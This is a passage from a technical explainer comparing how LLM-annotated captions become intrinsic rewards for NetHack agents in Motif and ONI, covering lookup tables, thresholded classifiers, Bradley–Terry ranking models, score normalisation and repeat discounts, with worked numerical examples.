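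The error also lasts for the rest of the run, because ONI doesn't send a caption to the annotator again once it has a label. Zheng and colleagues chose this rule to get a wider variety of captions into the dataset. Their annotator runs at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves a little randomness in its answers, so a borderline caption might get a different label on a second attempt. If the annotator labelled a certain helpful caption correctly in 70% of attempts, ONI would have a 30% chance of storing the wrong label for the whole run. Taking the majority of nine independent answers would reduce this to about 10%, but would require nine times as many annotator calls.

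Another option is to store several answers. In *LaGR-SEQ* (2023), a language model completes patterns for a reinforcement learning agent, such as the order for stacking a set of cubes. At temperatures above 0, the program queries the model ten times for each new state, stores all ten answers and picks one whenever the state comes up again. With ONI's labels, this method would reward the borderline caption about seven times out of ten, whereas a single stored label rewards it always or never.

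A designer can also check in advance how repeatable the labels are. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had the same annotator label events in 1,000 failed episodes of household tasks twice, in independent draws. This check measures the annotator's consistency but not its accuracy.

Majority voting can't correct an error that a language model repeats each time it is asked. In one test of ELLM, *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to judge where objects belong in a simulated house. The program accepts a placement if the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no", so asking again wouldn't normally change the verdict. In one of the four scenes, the model accepted only half of the correct placements.

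A person can correct wrong labels because a table of captions and labels is readable. Someone who knows the game could check the few hundred most frequent entries and fix the bad ones without retraining a reward model.

### Which environments suit lookup

Lookup should be enough where there are few distinct captions and they recur often, for example where a program writes all feedback from fixed templates. It will probably do badly where captions contain numbers, names or free text, since many of them will then appear only once.

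Captions written by a trained model are especially hard to look up, because the model can describe the same event in different words. Du and colleagues trained a captioner for Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Some of the captioner's training data was synthetic, with three to eight different captions for a single event. A lookup table would need a separate label for each wording. The agents in this experiment still did reasonably well, but they were trained with ELLM's similarity reward, which doesn't depend on exact matches.

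In ONI's experiments, lookup worked well in early NetHack, but its performance dropped sharply when the table received only 1% of the labels. Zheng and colleagues expect lookup to fall further behind a trained classifier when captions are noisier or more varied, but they didn't test this. The moving reward and the permanent errors follow directly from the algorithm, but how much they hurt learning is unknown.

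### Merging captions

A simple remedy for overly specific captions is to replace their varying parts with placeholders before the lookup. A function $\phi$ makes the replacements, the table stores labels for $\phi(c)$, and the reward is $\mathcal{H}(\phi(c_t))$ if the table has an entry for $\phi(c_t)$ and 0 otherwise. For example, "2 gold pieces." and "3 gold pieces." both become "NUMBER gold pieces." In the six-step episode, the captions for killing the newt and the jackal both become "You kill the MONSTER!", and the rewards change to 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, with the reward for the hidden passage still 0.

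Placeholders erase some distinctions that matter. Messages about 2 and 300 gold pieces can share an entry with little loss, since a binary label would probably be 1 for both. But "You have 2 hit points left." and "You have 80 hit points left." shouldn't share one. If the program also replaced item names, finding the amulet that the game is about would share an entry with finding a rusty dagger. Grouping numbers into ranges, such as 1 to 9 and 10 to 99, preserves some of the difference. But the designer then has to know which differences matter, and much of the appeal of using a language model was that they didn't have to supply this knowledge.

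Merging also weakens the protection against errors. One wrong label for "You kill the MONSTER!" would cancel the reward for every kind of kill.

Du and colleagues avoided the problem by asking the language model about one object and one place at a time, such as whether a vase belongs in the kitchen sink, instead of describing a whole room. Their program stores each answer for reuse. If there are five objects and ten places, for example, 50 answers cover all 100,000 ways of arranging the objects. This works only if each answer is independent of the others.

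A table can also accept near matches. In *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) store a language model's action suggestions, rather than rewards, and reuse them in states whose vectors are similar enough. On four text-based tasks, the store supplied 78 to 82% of the suggestions, and success rates were 1 to 2.5 percentage points below those of the best method in the comparison. The store's capacity, similarity threshold and refresh rate all need tuning.

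The similarity threshold could be hard to set for short captions. "The door opens." was among Motif's best-rewarded messages, while ONI's prompt labels "That door is closed." unhelpful, yet the two are close in wording and topic. The threshold would have to separate these two messages and still match the jackal caption with the newt caption, and there may be no value that does both.

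## A classifier with a threshold

Unlike a fixed similarity threshold, a classifier can learn from the annotator's labels which differences in wording matter. It is a small network that takes a caption and estimates its label, even if the annotator has never judged that caption. ONI's classification variant turns this estimate into a reward.

### From labels to a reward

For an observation $o$, the network computes a score $z(o)$, which can be any real number. The logistic function converts the score into a probability:

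$$P(y=1 \mid o) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z(o)}}.$$

This is the estimated probability that the annotator would label the caption helpful. The standard way to train such a network is to minimise the cross-entropy over the $n$ captions labelled so far,

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log P(y=1\mid o_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-P(y=1\mid o_i)\big)\Big].$$

A caption with label 1 adds 0.04 to the sum if its estimate is 0.96, but 3.2 if its estimate is 0.04, so confident mistakes cost the most. The reward compares the estimate with a threshold $\eta$:

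$$r^{\text{int}}(o_t) = \mathbb{I}\big[P(y=1\mid o_t) > \eta\big].$$

ONI uses $\eta = 0.5$. It applies the rule to labelled captions too, so the classifier's estimate can override a stored label.

Robotics researchers use the same construction with images instead of captions. In *PAKT* (2026), a robot learns four assembly tasks, such as inserting a peg or a memory module. A separate classifier for each task estimates the probability of success from wrist-camera images, and the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever that estimate exceeds 0.85.

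### ONI's network and its training

ONI's classifier uses only the caption from each observation, which it takes in as a string of characters. Two screens with the same caption therefore get the same estimate, even if the hero is healthy on one and dying on the other.

The network has five convolutional layers with 64 filters each. A filter slides along the text and responds to short patterns of characters, such as those in "kill". Pooling at the first, second and last of these layers keeps only the largest of every three neighbouring values, which shortens the result. Three fully connected layers of 128, 256 and 512 units and a single output follow. Working with characters helps in NetHack because the pattern "You kill the" stays the same even when the monster's name was not in the training data.

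Zheng and colleagues train the classifier on batches of 256 labelled captions. To prevent overfitting, they start continuous training only after 25,000 annotations. One pass through that many labels takes about 98 batches, whereas two batches would cover a dataset of 500, and continuous training would repeat the same captions many times. At ONI's usual annotation rate, continuous training starts after about 36 minutes, or 3% of the run.

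### The six-step episode at three thresholds

The estimates below are invented, and the rewards are those before any repeat discount.

| Step | Caption | Estimate | $\eta=0.4$ | $\eta=0.5$ | $\eta=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You kill the newt!" | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | "You kill the jackal!" | 0.93 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | "That door is closed." | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | "You kill the newt!" | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
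| 5 | "You find a hidden passage." | 0.41 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | (blank) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $\eta = 0.5$, the agent earns a reward for its first jackal, although the annotator has never seen that caption. The hidden passage still earns nothing, because its wording resembles neither of the labelled captions. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 gives all six captions the reward a NetHack player would want. But it would also reward any unhelpful caption with an estimate above 0.4, and "You miss the newt." might well be one, since it shares most of its characters with the kill message. At 0.95, the agent loses the reward for the jackal and gets exactly the same rewards as it did with lookup.

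If the estimates are accurate, the threshold expresses how bad the two kinds of error are. Suppose a false positive reward does harm $C_{\text{FP}}$ and a false negative reward does harm $C_{\text{FN}}$. At an estimate of $p$, paying risks an expected harm of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{FP}}$ and withholding risks $p\,C_{\text{FN}}$. Paying is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{FP}}}{C_{\text{FP}}+C_{\text{FN}}},$$

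so the right-hand side is the best threshold. A threshold of 0.5 treats both errors as equally harmful, while 0.95 implies that a false positive is 19 times as harmful as a false negative. In practice nobody knows these costs, and the estimates may not be accurate.

Two robotics projects adjusted their thresholds in opposite directions. In *VLAW* (2026), a model judges whether simulated robot attempts have succeeded. An attempt counts as a success only when the probability of "yes" exceeds a preset threshold, which substantially reduced false positives. The success classifier in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) learned from only ten expert demonstrations and overfitted them. A threshold of 0.9 seemed right on those ten episodes, but almost none of the robot's own attempts passed it, so the researchers lowered it to 0.5. A threshold chosen on captions from the classifier's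 training data could fail in the same way.

### How one label affects other captions

Training on one caption changes the network's weights, and other captions pass through the same weights. After a gradient step of size $\alpha$ on caption $c$ with label $y$, the score of another caption $c'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta z(c') \approx \alpha\,\big(y - P(y=1\mid c)\big)\;\nabla_\phi z(c)\cdot\nabla_\phi z(c'),$$

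where $\phi$ stands for the weights. (ONI's optimiser, Adam, rescales its steps, so for ONI this is only a rough guide.) The dot product at the end is large when the two scores depend on the weights in similar ways. It is probably large for the newt and the jackal, so a label for one raises the estimate for the other.

This lets the classifier work with few labels. Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the annotations, a few thousand labels in a run of two billion steps. Agents trained with the classifier still did about as well on the Oracle task as with all the annotations, whereas the performance of those trained with lookup collapsed.

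Labelling errors spread through the same dot product. Suppose the annotator labels the jackal caption 0 by mistake. The estimate was 0.93, so the factor $y - P$ is −0.93, compared with +0.07 for a correct label. The wrong label therefore changes the weights about 13 times as much, and it lowers the estimates for goblins and rats along with the jackal's. Correct labels for other kills then raise them again. If there are many correct labels, the error probably does little lasting harm, and the classifier may even still reward the jackal. With only a handful of labelled kills, one mistake could stop the classifier from rewarding most of them.

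*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) finds in its analysis that a small model trained on a language model's top answers predicts correctly if, within each class, the right label is more common than any wrong one by a certain margin. The analysis uses one error rate per class, so it fits scattered mistakes better than systematic ones. If the annotator misunderstands altars and mislabels every message about them, there are no correct labels for similar messages to outweigh the errors.

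The classifier can also misjudge a caption because it is worded like captions that deserve a different label. When a NetHack player kills their own pet, the game can show the message "You kill the poor kitten!", and it punishes the player with bad luck. The caption has only one more word than a typical helpful one, so a classifier that has seen only ordinary kills would probably give it a high estimate.

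*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that a policy can learn to reach states unlike the training examples, where the classifier wrongly predicts success. Preventing this in advance would require negative examples from the whole state space. ONI has some protection because a common caption that wrongly earns a reward will usually get its own label soon, though a rare caption may never be labelled.

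A caption's reward can also change more often than under lookup, where it changes at most once. Each update to the classifier can change the estimate for every caption, so a caption with an estimate near 0.5 may gain and lose its reward several times.

### Coins and artifacts

The classifier's reward is 0 or 1, so, like the labels it is trained on, it doesn't distinguish small successes from large ones. If an agent can pick up five small piles of gold in the time it takes to find one artifact, it earns five times as much reward from the gold. The repeat discount may not help, because piles of different sizes produce different captions.

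Using the raw probability as the reward, instead of comparing it with a threshold, does not restore this information. The probability measures how sure the classifier is that a caption is helpful, not how helpful the caption is. For example, the classifier could assign 0.99 to "5 gold pieces." and 0.6 to a caption about an unfamiliar artifact, and the agent would then get a larger reward for the coins.

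### The threshold ablation

Zheng and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 with a version that uses the raw probability as the reward. The agents did about equally well on game score, the Oracle task and both staircase tasks. Without extrinsic reward, a threshold of 0.5 was marginally better than the alternatives.

They suggest this is because the classifier's outputs move close to 0 or 1 during training. When the estimates are 0.99 and 0.01, all three thresholds give exactly the same reward, and the raw probability gives almost the same one. For much of the run, the experiment may therefore have compared four nearly identical rewards. Early in training, when the estimates were less extreme, the rewards presumably differed more, but this had no lasting effect on the results.

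Zheng and colleagues attribute the extreme outputs to ONI's practice of labelling each caption only once. The cross-entropy shows why this matters. If a caption has $n$ labels and $k$ of them are 1, its contribution to the loss is proportional to

$$-k\log p - (n-k)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = k/n$. With a single label, $k/n$ is either 0 or 1, and a network that can tell the captions apart moves towards that extreme. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) describes the same effect in classifiers trained on annotators' consensus. Any probability assigned to another label increases the loss, so the classifiers put most of it on one.

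If the annotator judged a borderline caption ten times and called it helpful six times, the estimate would move towards 0.6. The reward would then be 1 with a threshold of 0.5, 0 with a threshold of 0.7, and 0.6 if the raw probability were used. If every estimate lay between 0.4 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.1 would reward every caption and a threshold of 0.7 would reward none. The choice of threshold could then matter much more than it did in ONI's experiments.

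### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its estimates match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the captions with estimates near 0.7 really are helpful. A common measure sorts $n$ captions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by their estimates and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\Big|\text{share helpful in } B_m - \text{mean estimate in } B_m\Big|.$$

ECE stands for expected calibration error. If 100 captions have an estimate of 0.9 but only 70 are helpful, that bin's mismatch is 0.2.

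Calibration matters most when the agent is paid the raw probability. If the estimates are calibrated to the annotator's labels, the probability equals the expected label, and so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,P(y_t=1\mid o_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,y_t\Big].$$

The agent then has the same objective as if the annotator had judged every step. A thresholded reward doesn't guarantee this, because it is zero for a caption that the annotator would call helpful 41% of the time.

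Small errors add up, however. If the blank caption has an estimate of 0.02 when it should have 0, then 850 blank screens give a total reward of 17, about as much as 18 newts, unless a repeat discount removes most of it. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) found that raw probabilities worked reasonably well as rewards for robots but were not always well calibrated. It therefore set the reward to 0 below a threshold and to the probability itself above it. In the six-step episode with $\eta = 0.5$, this rule would give rewards of 0.96, 0.93, 0, 0.96, 0 and 0.

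Collecting several labels per caption would improve calibration. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared classifiers trained on the majority label with others trained on the full distribution of annotators' labels. A smoothed version of ECE was 0.082 for the majority label and 0.019 for the full distribution. Training on the individual labels one at a time worked as well as using their proportions as targets, so ONI could add each repeated answer to its dataset, though this would require more annotator calls.

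Label smoothing is a simpler method that trains on softened targets, such as 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 1 and 0. According to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), it can reproduce the overall distribution of labels but can't identify the uncertain items. In ONI, label smoothing would make the estimate for the newt less extreme but wouldn't mark the hidden passage as a harder case.

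The annotator could also state its confidence with each label. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) warns that such statements are often miscalibrated and vary with the prompt. Training a small classifier on these statements smoothed out some of the noise, with mixed results on some measures. Smoothing doesn't remove a shared bias, and *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) notes that soft labels from a teacher model can pass on its biases. If the annotator calls a useless message helpful nine times out of ten, an estimate of 0.9 accurately predicts the annotator's label but not whether the message helps in the game.

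Unfamiliar captions need a different remedy, since they have no labels to average. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, trained classifiers to distinguish examples of success from the states an agent currently reaches. Ordinary classifiers trained to convergence could assign nearly zero to everything the agent reached, and standard regularisation could create misleading peaks. Their alternative fits the classifier twice for each new state, once with that state added as a success and once with it added as a failure. If $p_1$ is the probability that the first fit gives to success and $p_0$ the probability that the second gives to failure, the reward is

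$$r = \frac{p_1}{p_1+p_0}.$$

If this method were applied to captions, the jackal might have $p_1 = 0.99$ but only $p_0 = 0.2$, because the labelled newt makes "unhelpful" hard to fit. Its reward would be 0.83. The hidden passage has no close neighbours, so both fits could reach 0.95, giving a reward of 0.5. Li and colleagues want this intermediate value because it encourages exploration. In NetHack, almost any strange message would get half a reward, which a threshold slightly above 0.5 would prevent. Fitting two classifiers per caption would also be far too slow for ONI, and even Li and colleagues had to approximate the procedure to make it practical.

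## A ranking model fitted to preferences

Unlike its labels, the annotator's preferences can rank a rare artifact above five coins. But each preference compares two captions, and PPO needs a reward for each observation. Motif and ONI's ranking variant convert the preferences into individual rewards using a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

### From comparisons to scores

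The Bradley–Terry model gives each item $i$ a hidden strength $s_i > 0$. An item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{s_1}{s_1+s_2}.$$

If the hidden passage has a strength of 6 and the newt a strength of 3, the annotator should prefer the passage in two comparisons out of three. A strength can't be negative, but the output of a neural network can. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore writes each strength as $s_i = e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ can be any real number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_1}$ gives

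$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, or sigmoid. ONI's classifier applies it to the score of one caption, and the ranking model applies it to the difference between two scores.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fitted this model to people's choices between short clips of an agent's behaviour. The paper likens the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. On the usual Elo scale, a score difference of 1.5 corresponds to about 260 points. Score differences add up, so if the passage scores 1.5 more than the newt, and the newt 1.5 more than the closed door, the annotator should prefer the passage to the newt 82% of the time and to the door 95% of the time.

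Once trained, the network scores each observation on its own. Motif's network takes only the caption as input. ONI's ranking network also takes the rest of the screen, although its annotator compares only captions.

### The loss, and what an abstention does

Let $q$ be the target probability that caption 1 is better: 1 if the annotator chose caption 1, 0 if it chose caption 2, and ½ if it abstained. The loss for the pair is the cross-entropy

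$$-\,q\log P(1\succ 2)-(1-q)\log P(2\succ 1).$$

Klissarov and colleagues write the abstention term as $\log\sqrt{P(1\succ2)\,P(2\succ1)}$, which is the same half-and-half average in another form.

Suppose the two captions have scores of 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so $P(1\succ2) = 0.82$. If the annotator preferred caption 1, the loss is $-\log 0.82 = 0.20$. If it abstained, the loss is the average of $-\log 0.82$ and $-\log 0.18$, or 0.95. A gradient step changes the gap between the scores in proportion to $q - P(1\succ2)$:

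| Annotator's answer | Target $q$ | Loss | $q - P$ | Effect on the gap of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | 1 | 0.20 | +0.18 | widens a little |
| Neither | ½ | 0.95 | −0.32 | narrows |
| Caption 2 | 0 | 1.70 | −0.82 | narrows sharply |

After an abstention, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. Using the half-and-half target therefore means counting "neither" as evidence that the captions are equally good. This is reasonable when the choice is between a blank screen and "It's solid stone.", but an annotator may also abstain because it doesn't recognise an item. If it abstains between an unfamiliar artifact and a blank screen, training moves the artifact's score towards the blank screen's.

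*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses a generalised Bradley–Terry model in which a tie is a third outcome with its own probability. The paper had no human-annotated preference data with real ties to test this on. Motif and ONI would have data with ties, since their annotators can answer "none" to any pair.

### Scores without a natural zero

Adding the same constant $c$ to every score changes nothing in the loss, because

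$$(r_1+c)-(r_2+c)=r_1-r_2.$$

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows the converse, that if a set of scores reproduces the preferences exactly, any other set that does so differs from it only by an additive constant. The preferences can therefore show that the passage is better than the newt, but not whether either should get a reward above zero.

The agent's return does depend on the constant. Over an episode of $T$ steps,

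$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,(r_t+c)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t+c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

If all episodes had the same length, the last term would be the same for every policy and wouldn't affect which one is best. But a NetHack episode ends when the hero dies, so its length depends on what the agent does. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c=0.1$, the constant adds 6.3 to the return of a 100-step episode and 10.0 to that of a 1,000-step episode, so the agent can gain reward by standing in a safe corner. With $c=-0.1$, the constant lowers the return by the same amounts, so the agent can lose less reward by dying early.

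Researchers who train agents to imitate experts have seen both effects, because their agents also learn from a reward with no fixed zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls them survival bias, which comes from rewards that are always positive, and termination bias, which comes from rewards that are always negative. According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), heavy penalties are especially risky when an episode can end in several ways, since the agent may take the shortest route to any ending instead of finishing the task. NetHack is an extreme case of this risk because dying is much quicker than winning.

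*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) deals with this by learning a reward for the state after the episode has ended, instead of leaving it at zero. In a ranking model, the annotator could compare "the game is over" with ordinary captions, and the program could subtract that caption's score from all the others. A reward of zero would then mean "no better than being dead". But almost every caption would probably get a positive reward, so the agent could again collect reward by staying in a safe corner.

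### Normalising the scores and cutting them off

Motif solves the problem more simply. After training the reward model, Klissarov and colleagues compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its scores over their dataset. The reward, before any repeat discount, is

$$r^{\text{int}}(o)=\begin{cases} z(o) & \text{if } z(o)>\nu\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad z(o)=\frac{r_\phi(o)-\mu}{\sigma},$$

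where $r_\phi(o)$ is the model's score and $\nu$ the cut-off, which they set to the median of the scores in the dataset. Adding a constant to every score raises the mean by the same constant, so $z$ stays the same. The cut-off then sets the lower half of the scores to zero, and an uneventful step costs the agent nothing.

The agent therefore gains nothing by dying early, but a longer life still gives it more chances to collect reward. So an agent trained on intrinsic reward alone would have an incentive to avoid the goal if reaching it ended the episode. Klissarov and colleagues removed this conflict in their runs without extrinsic reward by ending an episode only when the hero died.

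The cut-off also discards information. Motif's lowest-scoring messages include "You collapse under your load." and one about a kick aimed at the hero's own kitten. After the cut-off, both give the same reward as a blank screen, so the reward does not discourage the agent from causing them. Klissarov and colleagues accept this loss to remove noise from an imperfect annotator. The scores do contain some noise, since the harmless message "You swap places with your kitten." is also among the lowest. On the game-score task, Motif did about equally well with a wide range of cut-offs.

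ONI can't compute fixed statistics, because its dataset grows while the agent trains. Zheng and colleagues replace each part of Motif's rule with a moving or assumed quantity:

| | Motif | ONI's ranking variant |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model while the agent trains | fixed | keeps learning |
| Mean and standard deviation | from the dataset, fixed | running values from the agent's experience |
| Cut-off | median of the dataset's scores | 0, the median of a standard normal distribution |

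A cut-off of 0 rewards every observation that scores above the running mean. Because 80 to 90% of the screens have a blank caption, the scores can't follow a bell curve, which would put half of them above the mean. Suppose 85% of steps have a blank caption, which scores −1.0, and the messages on the other steps score 0.2 on average. The mean is then $0.85\times(-1.0)+0.15\times0.2=-0.82$, which is so close to the blank caption's score that even a dull message scoring −0.8 would earn a small reward.

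Motif's mean was probably further from the blank's score, because only 5 to 10% of its pairs had identical captions. If a share $b$ of the captions were blank, at least $b^2$ of the pairs would be two blanks, so $b$ was at most 32%. With the same invented scores and 30% blanks, the mean would be −0.16.

### What drifts in ONI

In Motif, a caption's reward stays the same throughout training, apart from the repeat discount. In ONI, the reward can change even if the caption's score doesn't. For example, if the jackal caption scores 2.0 when the running mean is 0.5 and the deviation is 1.0, its reward is 1.5. Once the agent has learned to kill more monsters, the mean might rise to 1.0 and the deviation to 1.25, which would reduce the reward for the same kill to 0.8. This partly resembles a rising standard, because events that have become routine are rewarded less and the agent has to do better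 than its own recent average. It may also weaken the incentive for a good habit just when the agent has acquired it.

The scores change too, because the reward model keeps training on new preferences. The loss doesn't fix their overall level, so they can all rise or fall together. The running mean corrects for this with some delay. *B-Pref* (2021) describes the general problem that the agent's reward is non-stationary while the reward model keeps learning, meaning that the same behaviour receives different rewards at different times.

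ONI's solution has a precedent. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) rescaled its learned reward every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The paper's reasons are that comparisons leave the reward's scale arbitrary and that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to that scale.

### The six-step episode with a cut-off of 0

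The normalised scores below are invented. The last column repeats the classifier's rewards at a threshold of 0.5. Both sets of rewards are shown before any repeat discount.

| Step | Caption | Normalised score | Ranking reward | Classifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You kill the newt!" | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2 | "You kill the jackal!" | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 | "That door is closed." | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
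| 4 | "You kill the newt!" | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 5 | "You find a hidden passage." | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 6 | (blank) | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden passage earns the largest reward, as a NetHack player would probably want. Its score depends on the annotator having compared this caption, or a similarly worded one, with others. Otherwise, the network's score is a guess based on the wording, as the classifier's was.

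Because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, a model with every score 1.5 lower would have exactly the same loss. Without normalisation or a cut-off, its rewards in this episode would be −0.4, −0.3, −1.9, −0.4, 0.3 and −2.4, a total of −5.1. The agent would get a higher total reward by dying before step 1, even though the model ranks all the captions correctly.

### What preferences can express, and what they cost

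Scores fitted to preferences put all the captions in order, which labels can't do. But the gaps between the scores don't measure how much more one event is worth than another. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap is the logarithm of the odds:

$$r_1-r_2=\log\frac{P(1\succ2)}{P(2\succ1)}.$$

If the annotator chooses the artifact over the coins in 95% of comparisons, the gap is 2.9, and if it does so in 99%, the gap is 4.6. These figures are the same whether the artifact is ten times or a thousand times as useful as the coins. If the annotator always chooses the artifact, training keeps widening the gap, so its final size depends on how long training lasts and on the other captions. The classifier's probability has a similar limitation, but the ranking model's order at least comes from the annotator.

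A consistent bias in the annotator's preferences becomes part of the score. Klissarov and colleagues noticed that Motif's annotator tended to prefer longer messages. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that the Bradley–Terry model can represent a consistent preference of this kind perfectly. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the annotator judged progress rather than length.

No scores can reproduce preferences that form a loop. Suppose the annotator prefers the passage to the newt, the newt to the five coins, and the five coins to the passage, each in 82% of comparisons. Each score difference would have to be 1.5, but the three differences around a loop must add up to zero. Such a loop can arise if the annotator judges one pair by exploration and another by wealth. If it compares the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three captions the same score.

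Preferences are also slower to collect than labels, because every query covers two captions. Klissarov and colleagues estimate that Llama 2 70B needs about 72 GPU hours on V100 processors to compare 100,000 pairs. At that rate, Motif's 500,000 pairs would have taken about 360 GPU hours, or 45 hours on a machine with eight processors. They expect 100,000 pairs to be enough to roughly reproduce most of their results.

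Labelling 70,000 captions individually takes 70,000 labels, but the same captions form 2.4 billion pairs, too many to compare. A ranking model can be fitted to far fewer, since 69,999 well-chosen pairs are enough to link all the captions and the network can generalise from one wording to another. The designer then has to decide which pairs the annotator sees.

### Which pairs to compare

This choice can change the reward even if the annotator's preferences stay the same. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each item comes up in the comparisons. In the loop of three captions, for example, if the annotator compares the passage with the newt ten times as often as it compares the other pairs, the passage scores about 1.2 higher than the newt, and the coins score halfway between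 them.

ONI's ranking variant keeps a list of captions and draws two at random for each query. Zheng and colleagues tested two versions of the list. One stored each distinct caption once, much as the classification variant does. The other added a caption every time the agent encountered it, so common captions appeared many times. Agents failed to learn when the list held only distinct captions, but learned the game-score and Oracle tasks when it included repeats.

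Zheng and colleagues suggest that the list of distinct captions produced too few comparisons involving the captions the agent met most often, especially the blank one. A rough calculation supports this. With 70,000 distinct captions, a random pair includes the blank about once in 35,000 draws. If the annotator compared 400,000 pairs in a run, only about 11 would include the blank, and those 11 would determine the reward for most of the agent's steps. If blanks instead made up 85% of the list, about a quarter of the pairs, or roughly 100,000, would compare a blank with a message.

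Most of the other pairs would consist of two blank captions. A network that reads only captions would learn nothing from these pairs, because both captions get the same score whatever the weights are and the gradient is zero. ONI's ranking network also reads the map, so such pairs can teach it that the map makes no difference when there is no message. A list with one blank entry can't teach this, which might partly explain the failure.

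A wrong score for the blank caption could distort the rewards for other captions as well as for blank screens, because it moves the running mean. If the blank scores 1.5 by mistake and the messages still average 0.2, the mean becomes 1.3, and a newt kill with a score of 1.1 falls below the cut-off and gets no reward. A repeat discount would soon shrink the reward for blank screens, but it couldn't restore the reward for the newt kill. The classification variant doesn't have this weakness, since a mistake about the blank doesn't change the threshold for other captions. This may be why distinct captions were good enough for the classifier.

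The explanation remains a hypothesis, because removing duplicates made every common caption rarer, not just the blank one. A direct test would keep the list of distinct captions but put the blank caption into a fixed share of the pairs. Motif is weak evidence that this could work, since its agents learned well even though blanks were much rarer in its pairs than on game screens. Common captions apparently need many comparisons, but not necessarily in proportion to how often they appear.

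The figure of 70,000 distinct captions comes from the failed run. The agent in that run didn't improve, so it presumably kept meeting the same early monsters and rooms. The figure isn't an estimate of how many messages NetHack contains.

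## Adjusting the reward for repeats, weight and changes in score

With lookup, classification and ranking, an agent that has found a rewarding message can earn the same reward by triggering it again. In the six-step episode, for example, the second newt is worth as much as the first. Motif and ONI therefore reduce the reward for repeated messages. They then multiply the reward by a weight and add it to the extrinsic reward. A third adjustment, which neither system uses, rewards the agent for changes in score instead of for the score itself.

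### The repeat discount

The repeat discount divides the reward by a power of the number of times the caption has appeared in the episode:

$$r^{\text{int}}(o_t)\;\rightarrow\;\frac{r^{\text{int}}(o_t)}{N(c_t)^z}.$$

The count $N(c_t)$ includes the current appearance and starts again in every episode. Both Klissarov and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues use $z=3$. A caption worth 1 then pays 1 the first time, 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third time. Its total for the episode can't exceed $\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 1/n^3 \approx 1.20$. Smaller exponents are much less strict:

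| Exponent $z$ | Total after 10 appearances | Total after 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no discount) | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 1 | 2.93 | 7.49 | none |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

In the six-step episode only the newt message repeats, so the discount changes only step 4:

| Method | Rewards after the discount | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
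| Lookup | 1, 0, 0, 0.125, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.125 |
| Classifier | 1, 1, 0, 0.125, 0, 0 | 3 | 2.125 |
| Ranking | 1.1, 1.2, 0, 0.14, 1.8, 0 | 5.2 | 4.24 |

The discount also limits the effect of errors about common captions. In the earlier example, where each of 850 blank screens gives a reward of 0.02, it cuts the total from 17 to 0.024.

Klissarov and colleagues wanted the discount to make the agent seek varied outcomes and to stop it fixating on objects it can't use. In their ablation, agents without the discount did fixate on such objects, falling into endless loops on the game-score task. The annotator favoured interacting with items such as armour and weapons, which is sound NetHack strategy, but the actions available in that task didn't allow it. With the discount in place, performance was similar across a wide range of exponents.

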